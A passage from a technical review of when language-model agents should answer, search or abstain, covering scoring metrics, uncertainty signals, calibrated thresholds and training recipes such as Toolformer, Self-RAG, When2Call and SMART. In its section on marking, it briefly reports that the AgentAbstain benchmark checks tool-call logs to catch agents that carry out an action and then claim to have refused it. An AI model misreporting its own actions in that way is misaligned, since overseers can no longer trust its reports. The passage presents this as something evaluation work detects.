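Wei and colleagues prove that a model can always raise its expected F-score by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. A less confident guess also helps if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4% on SimpleQA, so it would have gained by answering any question on which it was more than about 19% sure.

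RA-F1 cannot exceed 100%, so the threshold for guessing never rises above 50% and the implied λ never rises above 1. RA-F1 therefore cannot represent a setting in which an error does more harm than a correct answer does good. The implied λ for the three policies is 0.36, 0.54 and 0.58. RA-F1 ranks B above A, the reverse of their order by expected score at λ = 3.

RA-F1 can also stay almost the same when the error rate changes a lot. Zhang and colleagues trained one agent with no reward for abstaining and another with a reward of 0.4. The agents' RA-F1 scores were 0.556 and 0.561, but the first answered 43.6% of the questions wrongly and the second 19.3%. At λ = 1, their expected scores would be 0.116 and 0.276.

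| Measure | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (λ = 0) | 40 | 70 | 65 | B, C, A |
| Precision | 80 | 70 | 84.4 | C, A, B |
| Tool Productivity | 40 | 55 | 52.5 | B, C, A |
| TPC (lower is better) | 625 | 929 | 1,000 | A, B, C |
| Reliability (BAPO) | 60 | 70 | 80.0 | C, B, A |
| RA-F1 | 53.3 | 70 | 73.4 | C, B, A |
| Expected score, λ = 1 | 30 | 40 | 53 | C, B, A |
| Expected score, λ = 3 | 10 | −20 | 29 | C, A, B |

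### Questions with no correct answer

Adding questions that have no correct direct answer can change the order again, even though the policies behave the same way. Suppose B, which always answers after searching, gets all of these questions wrong. A abstains on 80% of them, and C on only 60% because its search results sometimes lead it to answer. If correct answers and correct abstentions count equally, B is best when these questions make up less than about 8% of the total, C is best between 8% and 56%, and A is best above that.

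Half the questions in Xie and colleagues' test set are unanswerable. Averaged over nine models, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. At those rates, search increases the total number of correct responses unless more than about 66% of the questions are unanswerable. For the weakest model, Hermes3-3B, that threshold is about 37%, so search lowered its total on this test set. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their unanswerable questions come from existing benchmarks and that real users may ask a different mix.

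They report the two accuracies separately, so readers can weight them by a mix of their own. TPC combines them, so it depends on the mix of questions in the test. RA-F1 and reliability have a further problem on such a test because their formulas give an abstention the same credit whether or not the question had an answer. If half the questions were unanswerable, a policy that answered every answerable question correctly and abstained on the rest would have an accuracy of 50%, an RA-F1 of 66.7% and a reliability of 75%.

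*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, which makes it right to act in one and to abstain in the other, and an agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting and always refusing both score 0%, and choosing at random without reading the task scores at most 25%. The best of the 17 models tested scored 59.5%. This score shows whether an agent can tell the two situations apart, but not which agent would do best in a job where one situation is much more common or one kind of mistake is worse.

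### Who marks the replies

Most of these counts come from another language model acting as a judge, and researchers give their judges different rules. Under Wei and colleagues' instructions, a wrong answer counts as wrong however much the model hedges. Xie and colleagues' definition of abstention includes expressing uncertainty, so a hedged wrong answer could count as an error on one test and an abstention on another. At λ = 3, each error that a judge mistakes for an abstention adds 3 points, so four such mistakes would raise C's score from 29 to 41.

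Xie and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4o-mini, against a human annotator on 100 responses to unanswerable questions, and the two agreed on 84. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labelled the response an abstention and the annotator did not. Xie and colleagues consider this bias acceptable because it does not favour any particular model. But all 100 responses came from GPT-4o-mini, so the check could not show whether the judge treats other models differently. Three judge models agreed on about 92% of abstention decisions, though a shared bias could also produce that agreement.

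A program can do some of the marking. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses questions whose answers are numbers, short strings or lists, which code can compare with the expected answer. AgentAbstain uses a judge to mark the final reply, but for tasks that change something it also checks the log of tool calls. This catches agents that carry out an action and then claim to have refused it. Searches should also be counted from the log.

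### What to disclose

Readers can recalculate most of these measures with their own penalties if researchers publish the number of correct, wrong and abstained responses for each type of question. The types should at least distinguish questions whose answer is in the sources, questions whose answer is elsewhere, and questions with no correct answer.

Accuracy and precision are sometimes enough to calculate the shares of correct, wrong and abstained answers. On HotPotQA, BAPO's figures imply 58.0% correct, 29.1% wrong and 12.9% abstained. The same model trained only to be correct got 60.0% right and 40.0% wrong, so BAPO scores higher at any λ above about 0.18. Averages over several benchmarks are less useful for such calculations. For the 3-billion-parameter BAPO model, the average accuracy and abstention rate over four benchmarks give a reliability of 52.3, but the published average is 51.3.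 Reliability involves a product of rates, so calculating it from averages can give a different result from averaging each benchmark's reliability.

Search counts should be broken down in the same way, by question type and outcome. Calculating Tool Productivity requires the number of searches behind each correct answer, and a single total would not show that 20 of B's searches ended in errors. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* partly does this by reporting accuracy and total calls separately at three levels of difficulty, which shows whether a method cuts unnecessary calls or makes fewer calls everywhere. Readers also need the search limit, the token count and the prices behind any combined cost.

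Researchers should state the penalties they assume for an error and for a search, even if they didn't choose them deliberately. For example, researchers who rank systems by accuracy alone are setting both penalties to zero.

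## How can a system tell that it needs to search?

A policy that searches selectively needs a way to pick which questions to search for. Wu and colleagues found that models often choose badly when they decide for themselves. Developers can instead measure something about the model or the question and have ordinary code start a search when the measurement crosses a threshold, which requires no retraining.

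### What a system can measure

A language model assigns a probability to every token it might write next, and the cheapest signals come from these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, for example, the system can use the probability of the top option, its lead over the second, or the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and highest when all options are equally likely. Two options at 95% and 5% give an entropy of 0.20, and at 60% and 40% they give 0.67. For a longer answer, the system has to combine the entropies of many tokens. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) computes six such scores, including the highest entropy at any token, the average over the whole answer and the average over its first 20 tokens.

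These scores take almost no extra computation because the model already produces the probabilities, though some commercial services do not disclose them. But high entropy can be misleading. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that it mixes lack of knowledge with inherent randomness. For example, a model that can correctly name Alan Alda as the actor who played Pierce may still split its probability between "Alan" and "The" as the first word of its reply.

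A system can also check whether its answers agree. It asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and searches if the answers differ. A refinement called semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning, so that "Alda" and "Alan Alda" count as the same answer, and calculates the entropy over the groups. *Predictive Prefetching* estimates that this takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as token entropy. Checking for agreement misses a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

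The system can also ask the model how confident it is. This takes only a few more tokens and works with any model, but the stated confidence changes with the wording of the request (*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, 2026). It can also be far too high, as GPT-4.1-mini's was on Humanity's Last Exam. In the experiments of *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), stated confidence was a weak trigger for retrieval until the model was trained to express it.

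Another option is a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, like the two that Wu and colleagues trained. One kind predicts semantic entropy without sampling. According to *Predictive Prefetching*, its predictions correlate at 0.82 with the sampled values, and it adds less than a millisecond per token. Such a probe would presumably miss the same repeated errors that semantic entropy misses. A probe trained on right and wrong answers might catch some of them. However, any probe needs access to the model's internals and may work poorly on kinds of questions it wasn't trained on.

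### Obscure subjects and improbable words

Some signals come from the question alone, such as how popular its subject is. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built the 14,000 PopQA questions from a database of facts and measured each subject's popularity by the monthly page views of its Wikipedia article. Models answered questions about popular subjects much more accurately than questions about obscure ones. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Retrieving a Wikipedia passage greatly improved accuracy on such questions, but it could lower a large model's accuracy on popular subjects because the passage was sometimes misleading.

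Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved only when the popularity of a question's subject fell below a threshold. This improved accuracy on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, since popularity predicts success better for some types than for others. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in, regardless of the subject's popularity, apparently because models can often guess the country from the name.

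Looking up page views is easy, but the system must first identify the subject, which is harder in ordinary questions than in PopQA's templated ones. Page views also measure the popularity of the subject, not of the particular fact. MASH is a famous series, so a popularity rule would probably let the model answer the Pierce question from memory, even if it confuses Alda with Sutherland.

A model may not need a fact until partway through a long reply. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this case called FLARE. The model drafts its next sentence without new documents. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least a threshold θ, the system keeps the sentence. If any token falls below θ, the system searches, adds the results to the context and has the model write the sentence again. The system never searches during writing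 when θ is 0 and searches at every sentence when θ is 1.

The draft sentence also serves as the search query, so a mistake in it can misdirect the search. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a draft in which Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania. He actually attended the University of Delaware. FLARE either removes the improbable words from the query or has a model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" Both remedies work only if the model gave the wrong name a low probability. Otherwise, FLARE would keep the sentence without searching.

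### Simple scores against elaborate systems

Later systems were more elaborate. DRAGIN ignores common words when looking for improbable tokens and builds its query from the parts of the text the model weights most heavily. Rowen compares answers across English and Chinese, or across models, and SeaKR uses the model's internal states. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes a parallel move towards models that request retrieval themselves, including Self-RAG, which is trained to do so.

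Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared eight of these systems with 27 plain uncertainty scores. They ran all of them on Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 questions from each of six datasets. For each plain score, a small classifier decided whether to retrieve once or not at all. The table shows, for three of the datasets, the share of replies that contained the right answer, with the average numbers of model runs and searches per question in brackets.

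| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6% (1; 0) | 63.6% (1; 0) | 31.8% (1; 0) |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6% (1; 1) | 61.0% (1; 1) | 37.4% (1; 1) |
| Highest token entropy | 50.6% (1.7; 0.73) | 65.0% (1.2; 0.22) | 37.6% (2.0; 0.95) |
| FLARE | 45.0% (3.1; 2.07) | 64.8% (2.1; 1.39) | 42.4% (3.9; 2.85) |
| DRAGIN | 48.0% (4.5; 2.24) | 66.6% (4.1; 2.06) | 45.6% (5.8; 2.92) |
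| Rowen (hybrid version) | 49.4% (55.0; 7.27) | 65.6% (53.4; 6.93) | 44.4% (61.8; 7.85) |

On the first two datasets, whose questions usually need only one fact, the entropy score did about as well as the elaborate systems with a fraction of the computation. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts, DRAGIN led by 8 points. Moskvoretskii and colleagues call the simple scores and the elaborate systems comparable on such questions, which overstates how well the simple scores did.

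DRAGIN's lead probably comes from searching several times rather than from knowing when to search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well each method recognised questions that the model could answer from memory. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random question the model can answer from memory above a random one it can't, so 0.5 is chance level. DRAGIN scored 0.46 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 0.62 for the entropy score. SeaKR scored 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The five plain scores they examined most closely were also far from reliable, ranging from 0.57 to 0.74 across the six datasets.

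The comparison understates the compute that some plain scores need. One score compares several sampled answers but is listed at only 1.6 model runs per question on Natural Questions, which seems to leave out the sampling. The classifiers also had the advantage of being trained on questions from the same dataset. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues moved them to another dataset, answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but the classifiers became worse at detecting what the model knew and tended to trigger searches more often.

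### Confident errors

A threshold on confidence cannot catch an error that the model makes confidently. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors in specialist medicine. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three medical sets. The last column shows how well the model's margin, the gap between its two most probable options, separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

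| Questions | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The margin worked well on the two sets where retrieval made little difference but failed on the set where retrieval helped most. On 200 of the specialist questions, She and colleagues also tested the probability of the top option, entropy, agreement among five samples and stated confidence. Agreement did best, with an AUROC of 0.522 (0.5 is chance), and the model often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. The others scored about 0.39, so the model was, if anything, more confident when it was wrong. Mathematical corrections to the margin raised its AUROC by at most 0.001, and no threshold did better than retrieving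 every time.

The exact figures are uncertain, since the paper's values for the margin on MedXpertQA range from 0.391 to 0.506. The questions also had ten options each, so random guessing would get 10% right. If the model knew a few answers and guessed the rest, roughly two thirds of its correct answers were luck, and no signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. But guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because She and colleagues also tested five larger models from 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, which got between 30.5% and 57.5% of the specialist questions right without retrieval, and the AUROC of their stated confidence was still only 0.408 to 0.614.

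She and her colleagues recommend retrieving by default unless someone has checked the confidence signal on the kind of question being asked. This is sensible advice in medicine, where missing information can do more harm than a delay.

Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to whether a search will help. *CWM* (2026) reports correlations of only 0.12 to 0.21 between token entropy and the improvement from retrieval. It calculated entropy over the input tokens rather than the answer tokens, which may partly explain the low correlations.

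### A router with two thresholds

A developer who picks a threshold by trial and error has no assurance about how many errors will get past it. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, set thresholds so as to limit the error rate. Their model acts as a judge. It reads a question and another model's answer, and decides whether the answer is true or false. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities that it gives to those two verdicts. For each answer, the system works as follows:

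1. The judge gives a verdict from memory, with uncertainty $U_1$. If $U_1$ is at or below a threshold $t_1$, the system accepts the verdict and stops.
2. Otherwise the system sends the question to a web search engine and adds the top three results to the judge's prompt.
3. The judge gives a new verdict, with uncertainty $U_2$. If $U_2$ is at or below a second threshold $t_2$, the system accepts the new verdict.
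4. If not, the system abstains and leaves the case for a person.

To set the thresholds, the developers need calibration data, a sample of cases in which they know the right verdict. They run the judge on every case both with and without search, and then try every pair of thresholds. For each pair they count the accepted verdicts, $m$, and the wrong ones among them, $w$. The observed error rate, $w/m$, may be low by luck, so they calculate an upper limit for the true rate by the Clopper–Pearson method:

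$$R^+ = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\; w+1,\; m-w)$$

BetaInv is the inverse of the beta distribution, and δ is the accepted risk, here 5%, that the upper limit $R^+$ is too low. The developers choose α, the highest error rate they will tolerate, and keep the pair that accepts the most verdicts while $R^+$ stays at or below α. If α is 20%, a pair with 80 errors in 500 accepted verdicts passes, because its observed error rate is 16% and its upper limit is about 19%. A pair with 16 errors in 100 has the same observed rate but fails, because the smaller sample raises its upper limit to about 23%.

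For any pair of thresholds fixed in advance, the true error rate among accepted verdicts is at or below $R^+$ with at least 95% confidence. This bound applies to the average over accepted verdicts, not to any single one, and it does not limit how often the system abstains. If the judge makes many confident errors, the calibration lowers $t_1$ and sends more cases to the search, and if the judge is also confidently wrong after searching, the system has to abstain more. An unreliable signal therefore reduces coverage instead of raising the error rate, as long as the calibration cases resemble the later ones.

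The proof assumes that both sets of cases are independent draws from the same source, so a judge calibrated on general trivia would have no guarantee on specialist medical questions. A new calibration is also needed if the judge changes, if the model whose answers it marks changes, or if the search results get worse. Badshah and colleagues tested this last risk by repeating their searches about three months later. Many of the pages had changed, but the average error rate stayed below α and coverage moved by at most 6 percentage points.

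The guarantee has a gap because the developers do not fix the thresholds in advance. They pick the best of up to a million pairs using the same calibration data, so the chosen pair may have done well partly by luck. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that divides δ by the number of pairs tried. With α at 20%, this correction cut coverage from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions and from 74% to 30% on HotPotQA. They consider it far too severe, since neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases, and use the uncorrected version for their main results. In their tests, the uncorrected version's average error rate never exceeded α.

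The next table shows the uncorrected coverage at α = 20% when Qwen3-8B judged its own answers and those from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Questions | Qwen answers, no search | Qwen answers, with search | Llama answers, no search | Llama answers, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | 82% | 22% | 47% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 8% | 48% |
| HotPotQA | 5% | 74% | 27% | 47% |

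The two figures of 100% are less impressive than they look, because this judge could have met the 20% limit without abstaining at all. With search results for every case, it gave the right verdict on 84% of Qwen's TriviaQA answers and 88% of its PopQA answers. The thresholds only reduced the number of searches.

Over half of the coverage recovered on each dataset came from asking the judge again with a different prompt, not from the search results. As a control, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the second prompt with the space for search results left empty. Coverage still rose from 5% to 57% on HotPotQA, compared with 74% with search results, and from 59% to 83% on TriviaQA, compared with 100%. In the paper's text, the controls without retrieval reach at most 7% on HotPotQA, which contradicts the paper's table.

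A better uncertainty signal also recovers coverage. On HotPotQA at α = 10%, coverage was 44% with a small trained add-on that predicted whether the verdict was right, 4% with entropy, and 2% with a simple probe.

### Checking the evidence instead of the confidence

In some tasks, a program can tell that information is missing without measuring the model's confidence. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave Qwen3-32B small tables of five candidates and asked which one, if any, could be shown to be the only one that qualified. One field that could change the answer was marked as not supplied. Bronder told the model that this meant unknown, not false, and gave it one tool call that would reveal the value. In 33 of 512 first responses, the model named a candidate without making the call. In one of these, it wrote that the field could matter, then treated the unknown value as a failure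 to qualify.

Bronder's checking rule runs after the model has answered. A program tries each possible value of the missing field and works out the correct answer for each. If these answers differ and the model has still named a candidate, its claim is unsupported, even if it is right. The program then makes the tool call itself and has the model answer again.

In a separate test of 64 cases with missing information, the rule caught 21 unsupported claims, of which 10 were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After 21 additional calls, the model had corrected all 10 wrong claims and kept the 11 correct ones. The new information seems to have made the difference, rather than just the second chance to answer. When Bronder replayed the 33 earlier claims, the model changed none of them after a tool response that contained no value, but withdrew all 33 after a response with a value that ruled out the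 claim.

This narrow result comes from one independent researcher's tests on two kinds of artificial task. A version of Gemma 4 made the call in all 512 of its first responses, so there was nothing to correct. Qwen's failures depended partly on chance. It failed on 31 prompts, but on 29 of them it failed in only one of two attempts. Bronder did not measure how often the rule would trigger unnecessary checks in ordinary use. Applying the rule also requires knowing which fact is missing, what values it could take and how each would change the answer. A database form might supply all of that, but a question such as "Who played Benjamin Pierce?" does not.

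## What training examples teach a model to search instead of guessing or refusing?

The thresholds and checks described so far work from outside the model. Developers can instead fine-tune the model itself to choose between answering and requesting a search, using examples of both. The main difficulty is working out which response each training question should get.

### From quiz results to search requests

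*When to Retrieve* (2024) adapts the quiz method for training models to say "I don't know". Trainers quiz the model without retrieval. The target response is still the correct answer for questions the model gets right, but for questions it gets wrong, the target is now a special marker that requests a search. Each question it gets wrong also produces a second example, which includes a relevant passage and has the correct answer as its target, so the model learns to use search results.

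Suppose a small model wrongly names Donald Sutherland when asked who played Benjamin Pierce on television, but correctly names the author of *Hamlet*. The two kinds of training data would then look like this.

| What the model reads | Target in abstention data | Target in search data |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | William Shakespeare | William Shakespeare |
| Who played Benjamin Pierce in the television series MASH? | I don't know | A search request |
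| The Pierce question with the series' cast list | (no example) | Alan Alda |

For a search agent, the request would also include a query, such as "MASH television series cast".

An unnecessary "I don't know" loses a correct answer, whereas an unnecessary search usually wastes only time and money. Borderline questions therefore need more care when a model is trained to abstain. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026), which trains models to abstain, fits a probe that separates known from unknown questions and fine-tunes only on those farthest from the dividing line. Developers of search data can label more questions as unknown with less risk. *KBM* (2024) samples several replies to each question, scores them for accuracy and certainty, and sets the threshold for "known" at 0.9. It then trains a separate model to predict these labels and searches Google for questions predicted to be unknown. By contrast,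 the simplest method of Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if one reply in ten was correct.

In *When to Retrieve*, Llama 2 models trained on Natural Questions and tested on PopQA answered 21.4% of questions correctly without retrieval, 35.9% with retrieval every time, and 36.8% when trained to choose when to retrieve. With a different training set, the figures were 21.2%, 36.6% and 38.2%. Nearly all the improvement came from having retrieval, and learning when to use it added 0.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

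The recipe marks a question as needing search when the model got it wrong, without checking whether a search would help. Its three kinds of example also leave out the case where a search returns nothing useful and the model should abstain.

### Toolformer keeps the calls that help

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had already found a way to test whether a call helps. They used ordinary web text instead of quiz questions, so they needed no answer key. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, produced its own training data in four steps:

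1. The model reads a few handwritten examples of tool calls, then proposes calls at various points in a text.
2. A program runs each call and records the result.
3. The program checks whether the result makes the next few tokens of the text easier for the model to predict, and discards calls that do not help enough.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the texts with the remaining calls and results inserted.

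The third step uses a weighted prediction loss over the five tokens after the call:

$$L = -\sum_{t=0}^{4} w_t \log p(x_t)$$

Here $p(x_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The weights $w_t$ fall from 1/3 for the first token to 1/15 for the fifth. Let $L^+$ be the loss when the model has read the call and its result. Let $L^-$ be the loss without the call or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. The program keeps the call if

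$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau$$

where τ is a threshold. Comparing against a call without a result prevents a call from getting credit for information that its own query gives away.

Suppose a search is placed before the name in the sentence "The actor who played Pierce on television is Alan Alda". Without the search result, the model gives "Alan" a probability of 0.05 and then gives "Alda" 0.5. With the result, these rise to 0.9 and 0.95. The loss falls by about 1.13, so the call passes a threshold of 1. If the result had only raised "Alan" from 0.8 to 0.9, the loss would have fallen by about 0.04 and the program would have discarded the call. The training data therefore contain calls where the tool supplied information that GPT-J could not predict well without it.

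The filter lets some useless calls through. In a text headed "Catch this fast train to success!", the model searched for "Fast train success" and got an irrelevant passage about a 1971 pop single. The passage still lowered the loss by 0.92, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5.

Toolformer learned some judgement about when to call a tool. On T-REx, a set of statements with a missing fact, it called a tool for 40.3% of statements when it could do so only if a call was its most probable next token. It correctly completed 44.3% of the statements for which it made no call, compared with 34.9% of all statements when its tools were switched off, so it tended to skip calls where it was more likely to be right without them. On WebQuestions, however, it called a tool for only 8.5% of questions, and its accuracy barely improved.

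Schick and colleagues therefore allowed a call to start whenever it was among the ten most probable next tokens. This raised accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5% on T-REx and from 19.3% to 26.3% on WebQuestions, but Toolformer then called a tool for 98.1% of T-REx items and 100% of WebQuestions items. The main results use this setting, so they mostly show that tools help GPT-J and provide little evidence that it can identify which questions require them. Toolformer was also sensitive to the wording of a question, did not account for the computation a call required, and could not refine a failed query.

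### Self-RAG adds markers to the text

*Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write markers about retrieval as part of its reply. One marker indicates whether to retrieve. The others indicate whether a retrieved passage is relevant, whether it supports the sentence the model has just written, and how useful the reply is on a scale of 1 to 5.

The researchers first had GPT-4 judge between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of marker. They trained a smaller critic model to copy those judgements, and used it to insert markers and retrieved passages into 150,000 example replies. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 on these replies. They left the retrieved passages out of the training loss, so the model did not learn to write passages itself.

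In use, the model predicts the retrieval marker before each sentence. If it retrieves, it writes a candidate sentence for each passage and ranks the candidates by their probability plus a weighted sum of its own scores for relevance, support and usefulness. Operators can change how often it retrieves, without retraining it, by adjusting the probability of "yes" needed to trigger a search. This threshold is usually 0.2, so the model searches even when it gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3.

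On 1,399 PopQA questions about rare subjects, the 7-billion-parameter version got 54.9% right. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same replies without markers, and given retrieved passages at test time, got 48.7%. The markers seem to help, but Asai and colleagues chose the 0.2 threshold to encourage frequent retrieval, so much of the gain may come from choosing between passages rather than deciding when to search.

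The labels have a more basic weakness as a guide to when Llama 2 should search, because they were made without testing what Llama 2 knew. GPT-4 was asked to judge whether web documents would help produce a better response, so a fact that Llama 2 knew well could get the same label as one it had never learned.

### When2Call and its four responses

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how a model with tools chooses among answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and saying that it cannot answer. If a weather tool requires a city, the model should call it for "Will it rain in Leeds tomorrow?" but ask a follow-up question for "Will it rain tomorrow?" If the only tool looks up student records, the model should say that it cannot answer either question.

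They built the data from existing collections of questions paired with tools. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, first removed questions that a model could answer without a tool. It then produced up to three versions of each remaining question:

- The original question, for which the existing tool call is correct.
- A version without one piece of information that the tool requires, for which a follow-up question is correct.
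- A related question that the tool cannot answer, for which the model should say so.

Mixtral also wrote the alternative responses, so every question came with one right response and three wrong ones. In a manual check of 100 rewritten questions, 9 had faults, all among the 50 meant to be unanswerable. Three of the faulty questions could be partly answered without a tool.

For supervised fine-tuning, Ross and colleagues used only the correct response as the target. They mixed these examples with ordinary tool-calling data and got the best results with two examples of calling a tool for each example of asking or declining. For preference training, they paired the correct response with a randomly chosen wrong one. They applied reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a relative of DPO, to models that had already learned ordinary tool calling.

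Rewarding a model for not calling tools can make it too reluctant to call them. To prevent this, Ross and colleagues added an equal number of pairs in which the better response was a correct call and the worse one was a damaged copy of it. The copy lacked a required detail, contained a wrong value or omitted one of several necessary calls.

The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The first three rows show how often it chose the right response on When2Call. The next two come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), an older test.

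| Measure | Ordinary tool training | Supervised When2Call | RPO When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the tool when it should | 97% | 88% | 77% |
| Asks for a missing detail | 27% | 71% | 64% |
| Says that it cannot answer | 17% | 40% | 66% |
| Correct calls on BFCL | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Avoids irrelevant tools on BFCL | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |
| Chooses a call when no tool is available | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |

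Ross and colleagues conclude that preference training strikes a better balance because it restored the BFCL score that supervised training had lowered. A 4-billion-parameter model's score recovered only partly, from 51.7% to 54.0%, compared with 57.9% before either kind of When2Call training. On When2Call itself, the larger model also abstained too often after RPO. It responded that it could not answer 138 of the 1,295 questions for which it had the right tool, up from 7 after ordinary training. The added pairs may have done more to preserve its ability to write calls than its tendency to make them. Because RPO and the added pairs were introduced together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

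These figures may understate the trained models' performance in practice. They come from comparing the probabilities a model gives to four prewritten responses, and a trained model may be more likely to use other wording. When the models wrote their own replies and GPT-4-Turbo sorted them into the four categories, the RPO model's F1 score, averaged over the categories, rose from 52.4 to 66.1. This is slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's 64.6 and GPT-4o's 61.3 under the same marking. The paper's claim that the GPT-4 models did better compares scores from two different methods.

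Every question in When2Call requires a tool, so a direct answer is never correct. The data can therefore teach a model to stop inventing answers, but not to answer from memory when it knows the answer. To teach that, trainers would have to add quiz questions that the model can answer from memory.

In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) built about 4.5 million preference pairs in which the better response is always a tool call. They report that the resulting models favoured successful calls over abstention, and attribute this to the fact that every question in the data had a suitable tool.

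### Reducing unnecessary tool use with SMART

*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the opposite problem, in which models use tools they don't need. On 66% of GSM8K questions, Llama 3.1 8B used a tool even though it could answer correctly without one.

The researchers collected mathematics problems, questions about changing facts, and vague requests that require more details from the user. GPT-4o divided each one into steps and used the known answers to label each step as suitable either for the model's own knowledge or for a tool (running code, searching, or asking the user). It also wrote a short justification for each label. The researchers then fine-tuned five models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on the same data.

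Qian and colleagues report that this reduced tool use, including questions to the user, by 24% on average. Calls fell by about 65% on the mathematics problems and 40% on the changing facts, but questions to the user rose by about 33% on the vague requests. That increase was desirable because the models recovered more of the missing details.

| Test and model | Overuse before | Overuse after |
|---|---|---|
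| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% | 37.8% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 30.3% | 15.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 35.6% | 35.2% |
| MATH, Mistral 7B | 12.5% | 7.8% |

On the harder MATH problems, Llama's average number of tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.88, but its overuse rate barely changed. The training seems to have reduced repeated calls more than unnecessary first calls.

All five trained models searched between 1.00 and 1.05 times per question about changing facts. Qian and colleagues call this near-optimal because each question requires current information. But every training question they kept involved at least one tool call, because they had discarded those whose steps all relied on the model's own knowledge. A model that had only learned to search once per question would score equally well on this measure. The GSM8K results are better evidence of judgement, since the trained models often used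 no tool there.

### When labels go out of date

Labels made by quizzing a model show what it could answer at the time, and fine-tuning can change that. With its tools switched off, Toolformer solved 14.8% of the simple mathematics problems in ASDiv, compared with 7.5% for the original GPT-J and 9.6% for GPT-J trained on the same texts without tool calls. Schick and colleagues suggest that training on many tool calls and their results improved the model's own arithmetic. Some calls that helped the original model may therefore have become unnecessary during the training that taught it to make them. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would repeat the quiz after fine-tuning and count how many labels had changed.

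Labels also go out of date when the model or the facts change. A newer model that already knows the answer to a question labelled for search will search unnecessarily. If a question is labelled for a direct answer and that answer has since changed, the model learns to state something false without checking. Trainers can reduce this second risk by labelling questions about changing facts for search, even if the model currently answers them correctly.

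Reusing one model's labels for another raises a similar problem. Without tools, Mistral 7B solved 17% of SMART's mathematics problems and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral solved 72%. Both were trained on the same labels. The smaller model's accuracy rose to 23%, but the larger model's fell to 70%, from 76% before training, when it had tools and chose when to use them. The labels may not have caused the drop, because a 70-billion-parameter Llama with a similar score without tools improved slightly after the training.

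Measuring a model's knowledge again after training can take little compute. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026), which trains small models to search, fitted confidence probes to several versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model without changing its weights. The probes were 89.6% accurate on the original version and 95.1% accurate on the supervised fine-tuned version, so fine-tuning did not make the model's knowledge harder to measure.

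### Changing tools and prices

The right response also depends on what tools are available. When Ross and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B questions but no tools, it still chose a tool call 67% of the time. They largely fixed this in their own models by varying the tools in the training examples and including some examples with no tools.

Tool costs can also reverse a label. Feng and colleagues calculate their labels from the tools a task requires and the cost of each tool. Suppose a task is worth 1 point and needs one more tool, which costs 6 units. The label is "continue" if each unit subtracts 0.12 points, but "stop" if each unit subtracts 0.20. Their classifier receives the costs and the weight given to them as inputs, so it can learn how the decision changes with cost, whereas a language model trained on fixed search labels doesn't receive this information.

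### Learning the form without the judgement

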